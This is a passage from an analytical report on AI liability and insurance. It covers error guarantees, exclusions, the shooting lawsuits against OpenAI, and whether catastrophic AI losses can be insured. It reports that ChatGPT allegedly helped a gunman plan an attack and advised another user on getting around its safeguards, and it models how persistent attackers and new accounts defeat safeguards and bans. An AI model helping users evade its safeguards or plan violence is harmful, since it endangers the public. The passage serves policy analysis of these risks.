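| Information asymmetry (fails) | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage AI | The insurer tests the model and sees its results |
| Adequate premiums | Uncertainty may make cover too expensive for small firms | Measurement reduces uncertainty, but testing costs money |
| Acceptable coverage limits | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | $1 million is enough up to a 7% error rate |
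| Public policy | AI may produce harmful or biased content | Biased refusals could still be a problem |
| Legal permissibility | The law on AI is unsettled | The contract largely settles what the vendor owes |

The guarantee deals with all three failures by paying a fixed amount for something both sides can count. It can do this because it excludes most of what makes AI liability frightening. For example, it would pay nothing if the refund model insulted a customer or leaked personal data.

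The Geneva Association admits that its ratings are subjective, and it rated generative AI as a whole. CSIS treats different kinds of failure as the same kind when it illustrates the problem of average losses. Its examples include the C$812 that Air Canada owed, Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who impersonated its executives with a deepfake. An insurer that covered only wrong answers by customer service chatbots would face a much narrower range of losses.

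Leung and colleagues assessed each risk separately, using six criteria adapted from Berliner's. They judged that hallucination, meaning plausible but false output, meets all six. Part of their reasoning is circular, because they treat several insurers' quoting a price as a sign that pricing is feasible. But separating the risks shows why one market can both sell hallucination cover and exclude AI. The risk they found hardest to insure is a fault in a model that many customers rely on, which could produce thousands of claims at once.

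That danger matters less when the losses are small and the insurer can limit how many customers depend on one model. Munich Re's *aiSure* describes its cover as suited to "high frequency, low severity events". Ordinary errors fit that description, so insurers are best placed to reward AI that makes fewer of them.

### Has insurance made AI more accurate?

There appears to be no published comparison showing that insured AI systems fail less often than similar uninsured ones, and no documented case of a buyer choosing a more accurate model to get insurance. Insurance could plausibly lower AI error rates, and a similar mechanism worked for underground fuel tanks, but the effect has not been measured for AI.

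Munich Re probably has the best data because it has sold this cover since 2018. Berger said in 2024 that its claims had come from chance or changes in the underlying data, and that it had seen no losses caused by mistakes by the customer's data scientists. Munich Re's checks could be making developers more careful. It could equally be that Munich Re accepts only developers who were already careful, or that it had seen too few claims for such a mistake to turn up.

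Insurance can help a company win customers for an AI model whose performance has been measured. MKIII, for example, uses AI to assess borrowers for small American banks and credit unions, and includes insurance in its service. Armilla evaluated the software, and Munich Re and Greenlight Re are among the companies providing the cover. The insurance pays if defaults exceed the model's predictions because of "excess errors" in the tool, but it doesn't cover losses from a recession or higher interest rates.

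Lucas reports that lenders using MKIII have together paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions of dollars of cover. But co-founder Bryan Adler said the main value was "capital relief", meaning lenders could hold less money in reserve against their loans. Insurers would be unlikely to back a model they couldn't predict, so the reserve rules may indirectly favour reliable models. The lenders' choice doesn't show that MKIII's model makes fewer mistakes than its competitors'.

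Evidence of demand for AI insurance is easier to find than evidence of demand for more accurate AI. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Companies that had already suffered serious AI failures tended to be more interested, perhaps because they had learned to take the risk seriously or because their systems were worse. If their systems were worse, an insurer that charged everyone the same price would attract the customers most likely to make claims.

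In October 2025, GARP, an association of risk managers, quoted one observer who had seen rising demand for "AI guarantees with teeth" and thought "actual liability" was driving it. This kind of insurance could make systems more reliable than customers alone demand only if liability has that effect, and one person's impression is weak evidence that it does.

An insurer could measure the effect of insurance on error rates by publishing its customers' rates before and after they bought cover, alongside those of similar companies it narrowly rejected. The comparison would help separate improvements caused by insurance from the insurer's skill in choosing good customers.

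### Can exclusions make companies more careful?

Excluding AI from a company's insurance can strengthen its incentive to prevent errors if the old cover was badly priced. In the earlier example, a flat premium gave the deployer no financial reason to halve its errors. If the insurer excludes AI and leaves its other prices unchanged, the deployer must pay its own legal losses, so it buys the improvement. This could happen in practice because much existing AI cover comes from policies that don't mention AI and premiums that don't account for it.

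An exclusion gives a company enough reason to reduce AI errors only if the company knows about it and can pay its own losses. A company that can't pay would still have too little reason to improve, and its victims would not be fully compensated because no insurer would cover the rest. A company also gets no advice about prevention from an exclusion.

A company might also respond by using AI less, which can increase errors. Suppose an AI system makes 50 errors a year on a task, a person makes 80, and the company's policy excludes the system's errors but covers the person's at a flat price. At the earlier example's cost of $520 for an uninsured error and $20 for an insured one, the company would expect to lose $26,000 a year from the system's errors and $1,600 from the person's. It would choose the person, adding 30 errors a year, unless the person cost at least $24,400 a year more than the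 system. Companies could realistically face this choice, since AI products scored higher than lawyers working without AI in the Vals AI test of legal research.

Broad wording could also encourage secrecy, because a company that expects to lose its cover for any use of AI has a reason not to record when its staff use it. Without those records, errors would be harder to trace and prevent. Insurers in a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey, quoted by CSIS, said they already collected "little data on AI usage" from customers.

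Ideally, companies would push the risk back to the businesses that can reduce it. A deployer that loses its own cover can ask its AI vendor for a guarantee or proof of insurance, and Armilla markets its policy to vendors whose customers make that demand. Small vendors may have to agree, but the largest model developers mostly don't have to, because there are only a few of them. CSIS reports that even big companies accept terms from these developers that they would refuse from other suppliers.

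No one yet knows whether exclusions have changed anyone's behaviour. The ISO forms are less than a year old, and many companies won't face an exclusion until they next renew their policies. Companies may also be cautious for other reasons. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, writing about Japan in the Geneva Association's report, says some firms may avoid high-risk uses of generative AI even when they could insure them, because they want to see what their competitors do first.

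## Does pressure to reduce ordinary errors also prevent deliberate misuse?

A shop's chatbot could handle almost every refund correctly and still help anyone who wanted to hurt people. Pressure to get refunds right would do nothing by itself to fix that. A chatbot could also refuse every dangerous request while getting one refund in ten wrong.

### A safeguard that fails once in 10,000 attempts

Suppose a safeguard fails at random on one dangerous request in 10,000. Someone who makes a single request out of curiosity has a 0.01% chance of getting an answer. For someone who keeps trying, the chance of at least one success is

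1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the chance that the safeguard fails on one attempt and n is the number of attempts. After 10,000 attempts the chance is about 63%.

| Dangerous requests by one person | Chance of success if the safeguard fails 1 time in 10,000 | Chance if it fails 1 time in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 78% |

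Halving the failure rate halves the risk from a curious user, but someone who makes 30,000 attempts will still probably succeed.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and that nobody stops the attacker. Real attackers don't choose their attempts at random, so they may need far fewer. But repeated attempts may not help against a safeguard that blocks a whole subject for the same reason every time, and a harmful project usually needs more than one answer.

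Providers can also detect and ban repeat offenders. If each refused request carried a 1% chance of a ban, an account would last about 99 attempts on average, and its owner would have only a 1% chance of succeeding before losing it. But someone who could open 100 accounts would be back to a 63% chance of success. The effect of bans therefore depends largely on how hard it is for a banned person to return, which an error rate doesn't measure.

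Greater accuracy can make misuse more dangerous. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps and the attacker can't tell which of the model's answers are wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will get all ten right about 11% of the time. At 98% per step, that rises to 82%. A company that improves its model for honest customers therefore needs better safeguards to keep misuse from becoming a greater risk.

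Customers may even push developers to weaken safeguards against misuse. A nurse who asks about a fatal drug dose for a good reason will see a refusal as a mistake. A developer could reduce such complaints by refusing less often, but that would also help people with bad reasons for asking.

### What victims of a user's crime must prove

Someone who sues a developer for negligence over a user's crime must show that the developer had a duty to guard against it. People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime, but there are exceptions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

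A company may also have a duty because it created the danger. The judge in *Garcia*, the Character.AI case, reasoned this way, finding that releasing the app had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" that the defendants could control (quoted in Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). But the person who died in that case was the app's user, while the victims of a user's crime may never have used the product.

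The harm must also be foreseeable. A developer can easily foresee that someone will use its chatbot to plan violence, but it is much harder to foresee which user will. Florida's Supreme Court said in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that a general risk can be enough to create a duty, while the particular facts matter in deciding whether the defendant's conduct caused the injury.

Causation may be the hardest thing for victims to prove. They have to show that the crime probably wouldn't have happened as it did without the chatbot's help, which is difficult if the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. A court may also decide that the criminal's own choice broke the causal link between the developer and the injury. The usual exception is for a crime the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can be liable when an intruder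 attacks a tenant.

### The Florida State University suits

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and seriously wounded five others. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026. According to Rinkerman, she alleges that Phoenix Ikner, the student charged with the shooting, planned it with ChatGPT's help over several months. She says ChatGPT should have refused to take part and alerted a person who could decide whether the police needed to investigate.

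Joshi brings claims for negligence, product liability and wrongful death. She also claims negligent entrustment, which National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls novel in this setting. Such claims are usually brought against someone who lent a car to an obviously drunk person. Joshi's entrustment claim depends less on how ChatGPT works in general than on what OpenAI knew, or should have known, about one user.

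OpenAI denied wrongdoing (PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). In September it asked the court to dismiss one of the FSU suits, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow replied in October that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct. No ruling appears to have been published by early December.

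Other people affected by the shooting have sued too, including Reese Gourley, a survivor (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* and a similar complaint by Madison Askins also name Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant.

### Florida's own suit

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 and filed a civil suit against the company and Altman on 1 June. Four of the ten counts allege unfair, unconscionable or deceptive business practices. The others are negligence, gross negligence, two product liability claims, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular killing to win on the deception claims.

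In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Uthmeier argues in the motion that OpenAI has publicly endorsed such limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." No decision on the motion appears to have been published.

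The same motion asks the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's reliability and accuracy. OpenAI could comply with that request without making ChatGPT more accurate, while the request about guardrails would change how it develops models. An injunction can also take effect before a disaster, and it doesn't depend on whether the developer could pay for the damage. The judge would still have to decide which guardrails were good enough.

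### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

The suits over a shooting in Canada test what a developer must do after noticing a dangerous user. On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 for repeatedly describing gun violence, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by the Chinese technology site IT Home. Its staff discussed telling the police, but the company decided against it.

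The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around OpenAI's ban by opening a second account (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia sued in September, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). By then, victims and their families had brought 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). These make up most of the more than 50 consumer-harm and wrongful-death suits against the company (Harrison Dupré 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*).

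OpenAI has asked the California federal court to dismiss the suits and says British Columbia should hear them. It also denies having the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). In early December Judge Jacqueline Corley ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT records with most redactions removed. She does not appear to have ruled on whether the suits can continue.

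OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. But Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT also advised her on getting around its safeguards. Both accounts could be true. If 1,800 refusals were 99% of the responses to her dangerous requests, ChatGPT answered about 18 of them, or about 95 if the refusal rate was 95%.

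OpenAI also says that she complained about a newer version of ChatGPT after a series of safe replies, said she would switch to other AI tools, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. A developer that blocks a dangerous user may only send them to a company with weaker safeguards, so liability would prevent more misuse if it applied to every developer. Ordinary errors don't have this problem, because fixing one company's refund chatbot doesn't cause wrong refunds at a competitor.

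These suits could also make it risky for a developer to monitor its users. The families can argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the danger because its staff noticed it, while a developer that never looked could say it didn't know. If courts impose a duty only on developers that have flagged a user, they will reward those that don't monitor their users. Courts could avoid this by asking what a reasonably careful developer would have noticed.

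A broad duty to call the police would also put innocent users at risk of being reported. Suppose 1,000 of a service's billion users are planning an attack. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000 will produce 900 correct warnings and about 100,000 false ones. Human reviewers could remove many of the false warnings, but they would also miss some real threats.

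| Case | Main question about misuse | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| FSU victims against OpenAI | Should OpenAI have recognised the danger and alerted someone? | OpenAI asked for dismissal in September 2026, and a widow answered its free-speech defence in October |
| Florida against OpenAI | Can a court require outside guardrails before more harm occurs? | The state asked for a temporary injunction in September 2026 |
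| Tumbler Ridge victims and British Columbia against OpenAI | Must a developer warn the police about a user it has banned? | The judge ordered the release of chat records in December 2026 |

National Law Review also mentions a California suit alleging that ChatGPT enabled a murder-suicide. None of these cases involves casualties on the scale of catastrophic misuse, but they are the closest tests, because a court that finds no duty to prevent a shooting will probably be reluctant to find a duty to prevent a larger attack planned in the same way.

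### What standard insurance leaves out

If courts hold developers liable for users' crimes, insurers will have a reason to care about misuse, but only for harms their policies cover. Standard general liability policies exclude injuries from war, including undeclared war and insurrection. Insurers also routinely exclude nuclear and radioactive harm. Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of power grids, telecommunications networks and other infrastructure that the policyholder doesn't control.

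The scope of these exclusions can be uncertain. In 2017 a cyberattack called NotPetya, which the American government blamed on Russia's military, damaged thousands of computers at the drug company Merck. Merck's insurers argued that the war exclusion in its property policies applied, but a New Jersey appeals court disagreed in 2023. By then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to exclude state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies.

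| Possible result of misuse | Likely treatment under standard policies |
|---|---|
| A shooting planned with a chatbot | General liability may cover the developer, unless its policy excludes AI |
| A criminal gang's ransomware attack | Cyber insurance usually covers the victim |
| A major cyberattack backed by a foreign state | Many cyber policies exclude it |
| An attack that shuts down a power grid | Cyber policies commonly exclude losses from the power failure |
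| A release of radioactive material | Most policies exclude it |

Insurers therefore have most reason to prevent crimes that are serious but not catastrophic. Policy limits also weaken their incentive to prevent catastrophes. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 prevents $5 million of expected harm a year. If the insurer's policy pays at most $50 million, the safeguard reduces its expected payout by only $25,000 a year.

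### Do insurers test for misuse?

AIUC-1, the certification standard behind AIUC's insurance, comes closest to addressing deliberate misuse. When it first appeared in 2025, it required companies to implement or document safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. A deployer could presumably meet many of these requirements by citing the developer's safeguards, which might give the developer little reason to strengthen them.

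Even extensive testing can miss a weakness that a persistent attacker would find. ElevenLabs reported 5,835 tests of its voice agent. If all of them had targeted one safeguard that failed at random once in 10,000 attempts, it would still have had a 56% chance of passing every test. The tests covered 14 kinds of risk, so each safeguard faced fewer attempts. Expert testers can find weaknesses faster than random attempts would, but the number of tests doesn't show how hard the testers tried to find them.

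The other insurers don't seem to test for deliberate misuse, since Munich Re tests performance on an agreed task and Testudo avoids invasive audits. No insurer appears to have published results showing how well a model resists attempts to use it to cause mass casualties.

AIUC's interest in misuse may also come more from its founders' backgrounds than from insurance claims. Trout and colleagues disclose that Kvist used to lead product work at Anthropic and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. They would have had reason to include catastrophic misuse in the standard even if no insurer had ever paid a claim for it.

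### The best case for spillover

Work on ordinary errors could still make misuse safeguards cheaper. Suppose a system for recording and reviewing conversations costs a company $2 million a year and saves it $2.2 million in ordinary legal claims. Adding a check for dangerous users costs $300,000 and saves another $500,000. The company will pay for both. Without the ordinary claims, it would have to spend $2.3 million to save $500,000, so it would pay for neither.

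In May 2026, OpenAI announced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that lets adult users choose someone for OpenAI to notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. Rinkerman connects the feature partly to concern about self-harm, the subject of many of the earlier lawsuits. OpenAI uses automated detection followed by trained reviewers to identify users at risk, and the same process could identify threats to other people. The notification wouldn't stop many attackers, because they could leave the feature off.

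Companies can use the same staff, as well as the same software, to reduce ordinary errors and prevent misuse. A team that can withdraw a faulty update within an hour can use the same procedure when somebody discovers a way past a safeguard. Testers who learn how a chatbot's behaviour changes in long conversations with suicidal users may be better at noticing similar changes in conversations about violence. Trout and colleagues add that some techniques that made AI easier to control also made it more useful, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep improving those techniques.

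But the testers have limited time. If ordinary errors lead to most of the claims, a company may assign its best staff to those errors and leave fewer for misuse. Tumbler Ridge also shows that using the same equipment for both problems isn't enough to prevent misuse. OpenAI had already identified and banned the user, but it didn't call the police, and she was able to open another account. A company that had bought monitoring to reduce ordinary errors would still have had to decide when to warn the police.

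No one appears to have published a study of whether companies under more pressure over ordinary errors have stronger safeguards against misuse. That pressure could plausibly also help prevent misuse by improving monitoring and incident response, where the costs of handling errors and misuse overlap most. It is less likely to improve specialised work, such as judging whether an answer would really help someone make a biological weapon.

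### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A company can therefore change how well a product resists misuse without changing the underlying model.

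Ordinary customer demand doesn't explain these restrictions well, because they make Fable less useful to some honest customers. Fable may refuse biologists' legitimate questions, for example, and those customers have to apply for the other version. Lawsuits don't explain the choice of subjects well either. The prominent suits over users' crimes concern shootings and a murder-suicide, while Fable's strongest safeguards cover cyberattacks and biology, where a single user might do far more damage.

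Anthropic's own safety policy is a better explanation. Since 2023 the company has committed to adding protections as its models become more dangerous. It first applied its stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. AIUC didn't launch publicly until that July, and Joshi didn't sue OpenAI until a year later. Fear of future liability may still have influenced Anthropic, since a company can prepare for lawsuits before anyone files them.

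California's reporting law, S.B. 53, and the European Union's AI Act also put some pressure on developers, whether or not a victim wins a lawsuit. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. But the penalties under S.B. 53 are small, and a company's voluntary policy binds only that company. The FSU and Tumbler Ridge rulings could therefore matter most for developers that wouldn't restrict their models without a threat of damages.

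## Can catastrophic AI losses be priced and paid for?

If a court held a developer liable for a catastrophe, the victims could collect only what the developer and its insurers could pay. According to Trout, the largest property and liability policies, such as those of airlines and nuclear operators, appear to pay at most a few billion dollars each. Some companies hold several policies, but Trout estimates that the limit on any one company's total coverage is about $20 billion.

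The industry as a whole has far more. American property and casualty insurers, which cover most risks other than life and health, have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Surplus is what an insurer has left after setting aside money for the claims it expects. But this surplus backs every home, car and business policy they have sold. On Trout's rough estimate, insurers have promised up to $30–45 trillion under those policies, so the surplus would cover only 2–4% of that. They can safely promise so much because losses such as house fires in different cities are mostly unrelated, so insurers rarely have to pay a large share of their policies at once.

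Even the whole surplus might not be enough. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Lloyd's of London that a major cyberattack could cost the American economy $1.1 trillion over five years. That same year, the cyber insurer Coalition estimated insured American losses at about $30 billion in a one-in-250 year. The two estimates describe different events, but they suggest that victims would bear most of the cost of the worst attacks.

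### How much cover AI developers have

*Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (Semafor, 2025) cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though accounts of the amount differed. Even the highest figure was 0.5% of the $60 billion OpenAI had raised from investors by then. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

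Anthropic had already agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for copyright infringement, and its insurance did not cover the whole amount. EconoFact notes that it is unclear how much the company paid out of its own funds. The settlement was large but far from catastrophic, since nobody was hurt and the parties could negotiate a total in advance.

Anthropic filed a prospectus on 26 October 2026 for a planned stock market listing. In it, the company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also warns that a single insurer, or even the entire industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). It says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig,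 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so these warnings are weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. They are better evidence of what insurance Anthropic can get, because the company knows what insurers have offered it.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover claims against the other party without limit. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes an indemnity that protects Anthropic's business customers against intellectual property claims over its service and outputs, unless the customer modified the output. If 10,000 customers each faced a $200,000 claim over similar outputs, Anthropic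 would owe $2 billion, so it has a strong reason to prevent such claims. But if the uncapped indemnities cover only intellectual property, they would not help a customer whose systems were wrecked in an AI-assisted cyberattack.

Anthropic could pay a large judgment without insurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. In 2025, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt the company. But Mowshowitz also counts about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, so the victims of a disaster might have to compete with Anthropic's suppliers for the money.

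| Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Up to $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for AI risks in 2025 |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
| About $20 billion | Trout's ceiling on commercial cover for one company |
| $131 billion | Anthropic's money on hand, as calculated by Mowshowitz |
| About $1.1 trillion | Surplus of all American property and casualty insurers |
| $1.1 trillion | Lloyd's estimate of American losses from a major cyberattack |

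Trout doubts that having more money available would by itself make developers more careful. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a major accident, because the race for market share matters more to them. If this intuition is right, insurance would have to change developers' behaviour through its price or its conditions.

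### What catastrophic cover would cost

After talking to insurers, Trout thinks a few might sell a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the policy limit. Trout expects that insurers won't offer much more than $500 million. Companies usually pay 0.05–0.5% of the limit for cyber insurance. A $500 million policy for catastrophic AI risks would cost $30–50 million a year, compared with $250,000 to $2.5 million at cyber rates.

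Suppose an insurer plans to spend half its premiums on claims, which is within the usual range. An annual premium of 6–10% of the $500 million limit would then cover one full loss every 20 to 33 years. Nobody has enough data to say that AI catastrophes will happen that often, so the insurer would be charging partly for its uncertainty. That charge could encourage a developer to reveal more about its safeguards, but only if good evidence lowered the price.

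The price might also be too small to matter. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so a $50 million premium would be about 0.3% of that. Its managers would have little financial reason to delay a profitable model to get a discount on the premium. Anthropic warns investors that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position.

Trout wants the law to require each leading developer to carry at least $2 billion of insurance, which is more than insurers seem willing to sell. The government would therefore have to persuade developers to set up the mutual described earlier, or force insurers to form a joint pool.

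### Why selling more policies doesn't spread the risk

Insurers normally become safer as they add customers, because one customer's loss doesn't make another's more likely. But when thousands of customers rely on the same AI model, one fault in it can cause losses for many of them at once. Insurers call this problem accumulation.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance a year of making a $1 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will usually receive between 80 and 120 a year, so $150 million would almost certainly be enough. Now suppose the customers all use one model, which has a 1% chance each year of a fault that leads every customer to make a claim. The insurer still expects to pay an average of $100 million a year, but it will pay nothing in about 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

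Real cases lie somewhere between these two. The usual size of the swings in the insurer's average loss per policy is

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of one customer's loss (about $99,500 here), n is the number of customers, and ρ is the correlation between any two customers' losses. Adding customers shrinks the second term under the square root but leaves the first unchanged.

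| Correlation between customers | Typical swing per policy with 10,000 customers | With 1 million customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $1,000 | $100 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $9,950 |
| 1 (one shared fault) | $99,500 | $99,500 |

The insurer collects $10,000 per policy to cover expected claims. If the correlation between customers' losses is only 0.01, average claims per policy typically differ from the expected amount by another $10,000, and insuring 100 times as many customers hardly reduces that variation.

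Passing the risk to reinsurers, which insure other insurers, may not help much either. Reinsurers normally balance storms in one country against fires in another, but a bank in Ohio and a hospital in Osaka may use the same AI model, so one flaw could cause losses at both at the same time. CSIS compares the danger to terrorism or a pandemic for this reason.

An insurer can limit how many of its customers depend on one model only if it knows which models they use. It can also cap its total payment for one event, which protects the insurer but leaves customers with unpaid losses.

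When one fault in an AI model harms many businesses, those businesses' insurers can owe far more in total than the developer's insurer. Policies often limit the payment for a single mistake, however many people sue. If the developer's policy pays at most $5 million per mistake, its insurer owes no more than that, even if the fault harms 10,000 businesses. But if each of those businesses has its own $5 million policy, their insurers could owe a total of $50 billion. Those insurers would have the most reason to want a safer model, yet the businesses they insure have little power to change it.

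Insurers can afford some failures that hit many customers at once. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted businesses around the world and caused insured losses of between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Early reports suggest that cyber premiums barely changed. An AI fault that stopped work for a day might cause similar losses, but one that corrupted customers' records for months before anybody noticed could cost far more.

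### Terrorism insurance before and after 11 September 2001

Before September 2001, American commercial insurance policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but American insurers had not reacted much. The attacks of 11 September caused about $80 billion of damage, and insurers owed $32.5 billion of it. At the time, they were the most expensive event in insurance history.

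Insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. Chicago's O'Hare airport had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. The danger could not have grown that much overnight. Insurers had not allowed for a large attack in the old price, and the new one may have been too high because they were short of capital and feared another attack.

A building's owner could have learned little from either price about which precautions were worth buying. Specialist firms have since developed models of terrorism risk, and Trout has found some evidence that premiums now vary between industries. Underwriters still consider the models very uncertain, though better than nothing.

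AI insurance could follow a similar path, since much of the existing cover for AI losses is implicit and not priced into premiums. Insurers have at least reacted sooner than they did to terrorism, adding exclusions before any catastrophe. But if a disaster came before most policies had changed, insurers might withdraw cover just when businesses were most willing to pay for safer systems.

### The pandemic and two kinds of insurer

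Life insurers came through the Covid-19 pandemic fairly well. They had planned for one, using records of past epidemics and models of how disease spreads, and European rules already required them to hold capital against a sudden rise in deaths.

Property and casualty insurers took heavy losses on business interruption insurance, which replaces a company's income when it has to close. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them. Trout gives no totals for either group, so the comparison is better evidence of which insurers were surprised than of how much they lost.

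Suppose a life insurer and a business interruption insurer each expect five claims a year for every 1,000 customers. If a pandemic causes two more deaths, the life insurer's claims rise by 40%, which is painful but possible to plan for. If a lockdown closes 500 of the 1,000 businesses, the business interruption insurer's claims rise a hundredfold.

The life insurer had to know that a new disease could kill people, while the business interruption insurer had to predict how governments would respond and how judges would read its contracts. Trout also blames the pandemic for much of the surge in ransomware claims, because companies moved to remote work before they could secure it.

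### Can insurers price what has never happened?

Trout concludes that insurers price recognised dangers fairly well, even with little data, but fail badly on dangers they haven't thought of. Nuclear insurance is the best example of their success. In 1981, premiums implied one serious accident per 400 years of a reactor's operation, 50 times the rate in an official study. Later accident records supported the insurers' estimate.

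The evidence from cyber insurance is weaker than it looks. In 2017, the WannaCry attack caused $60 million in insured losses and NotPetya caused $3 billion. Cyber insurers still spent only 32.4% of their premiums on claims that year, which Trout takes as a sign that they had allowed for such attacks. But Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion for NotPetya under property policies, so much of the cost fell outside the cyber insurers' accounts.

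A long run of profits can also come from luck. If a disaster has a one in 250 chance of happening each year, there is a 92% chance that it won't happen in 20 years. An insurer that charged nothing for the risk would probably look successful during that time. Insurers also protect themselves with exclusions and policy limits, so their profits partly reflect avoiding the largest losses rather than pricing them correctly.

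Recognised and unrecognised dangers are easier to tell apart in hindsight. Insurers knew about terrorism before 2001 and pandemics before 2020, but they had not thought through how large an attack could be or how a disease could close businesses where nobody was infected. Similarly, an insurer may know that AI could help someone attack a bank without realising how many of its own customers would stop trading if that bank failed.

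Specialist AI insurers may be in less danger than insurers that don't think they cover AI losses. A specialist chooses which failures to cover and limits how much it will pay. An insurer with thousands of older property and liability policies may discover its exposure only when the claims arrive, as business interruption insurers did.

### Making insurers estimate imaginary disasters

Insurers could look for that exposure before a disaster. For years, the federal government has required them to estimate what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes doing the same for the most severe AI risks.

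Suppose officials asked insurers how much they would owe if a popular coding assistant added the same security flaw to thousands of companies' software and criminals exploited it for a week. One insurer expects to owe $200 million under its cyber policies, then checks its other policies and finds another $300 million in professional liability claims and $100 million in property claims. If it has only $500 million available to cover the $600 million total, it learns that this one flaw could bankrupt it.

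Regulators could add up the answers from every insurer to see whether the industry could pay. They could also see where insurers disagreed about the same exclusion and get the wording clarified before anyone depended on it. The figures would be poor at first because, according to CSIS, insurers mostly can't see which models their customers use. But having to answer every year would give insurers a reason to start asking their customers.

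The exercise would reveal much less about how likely the disaster is. If the coding flaw would cost insurers $20 billion and has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected cost is $20 million a year. If the chance is one in 100,000, it is $200,000. Even a perfect estimate of the damage wouldn't help an insurer choose between those prices, and the insurer would still need to test the assistants to find out which developer's was safest.

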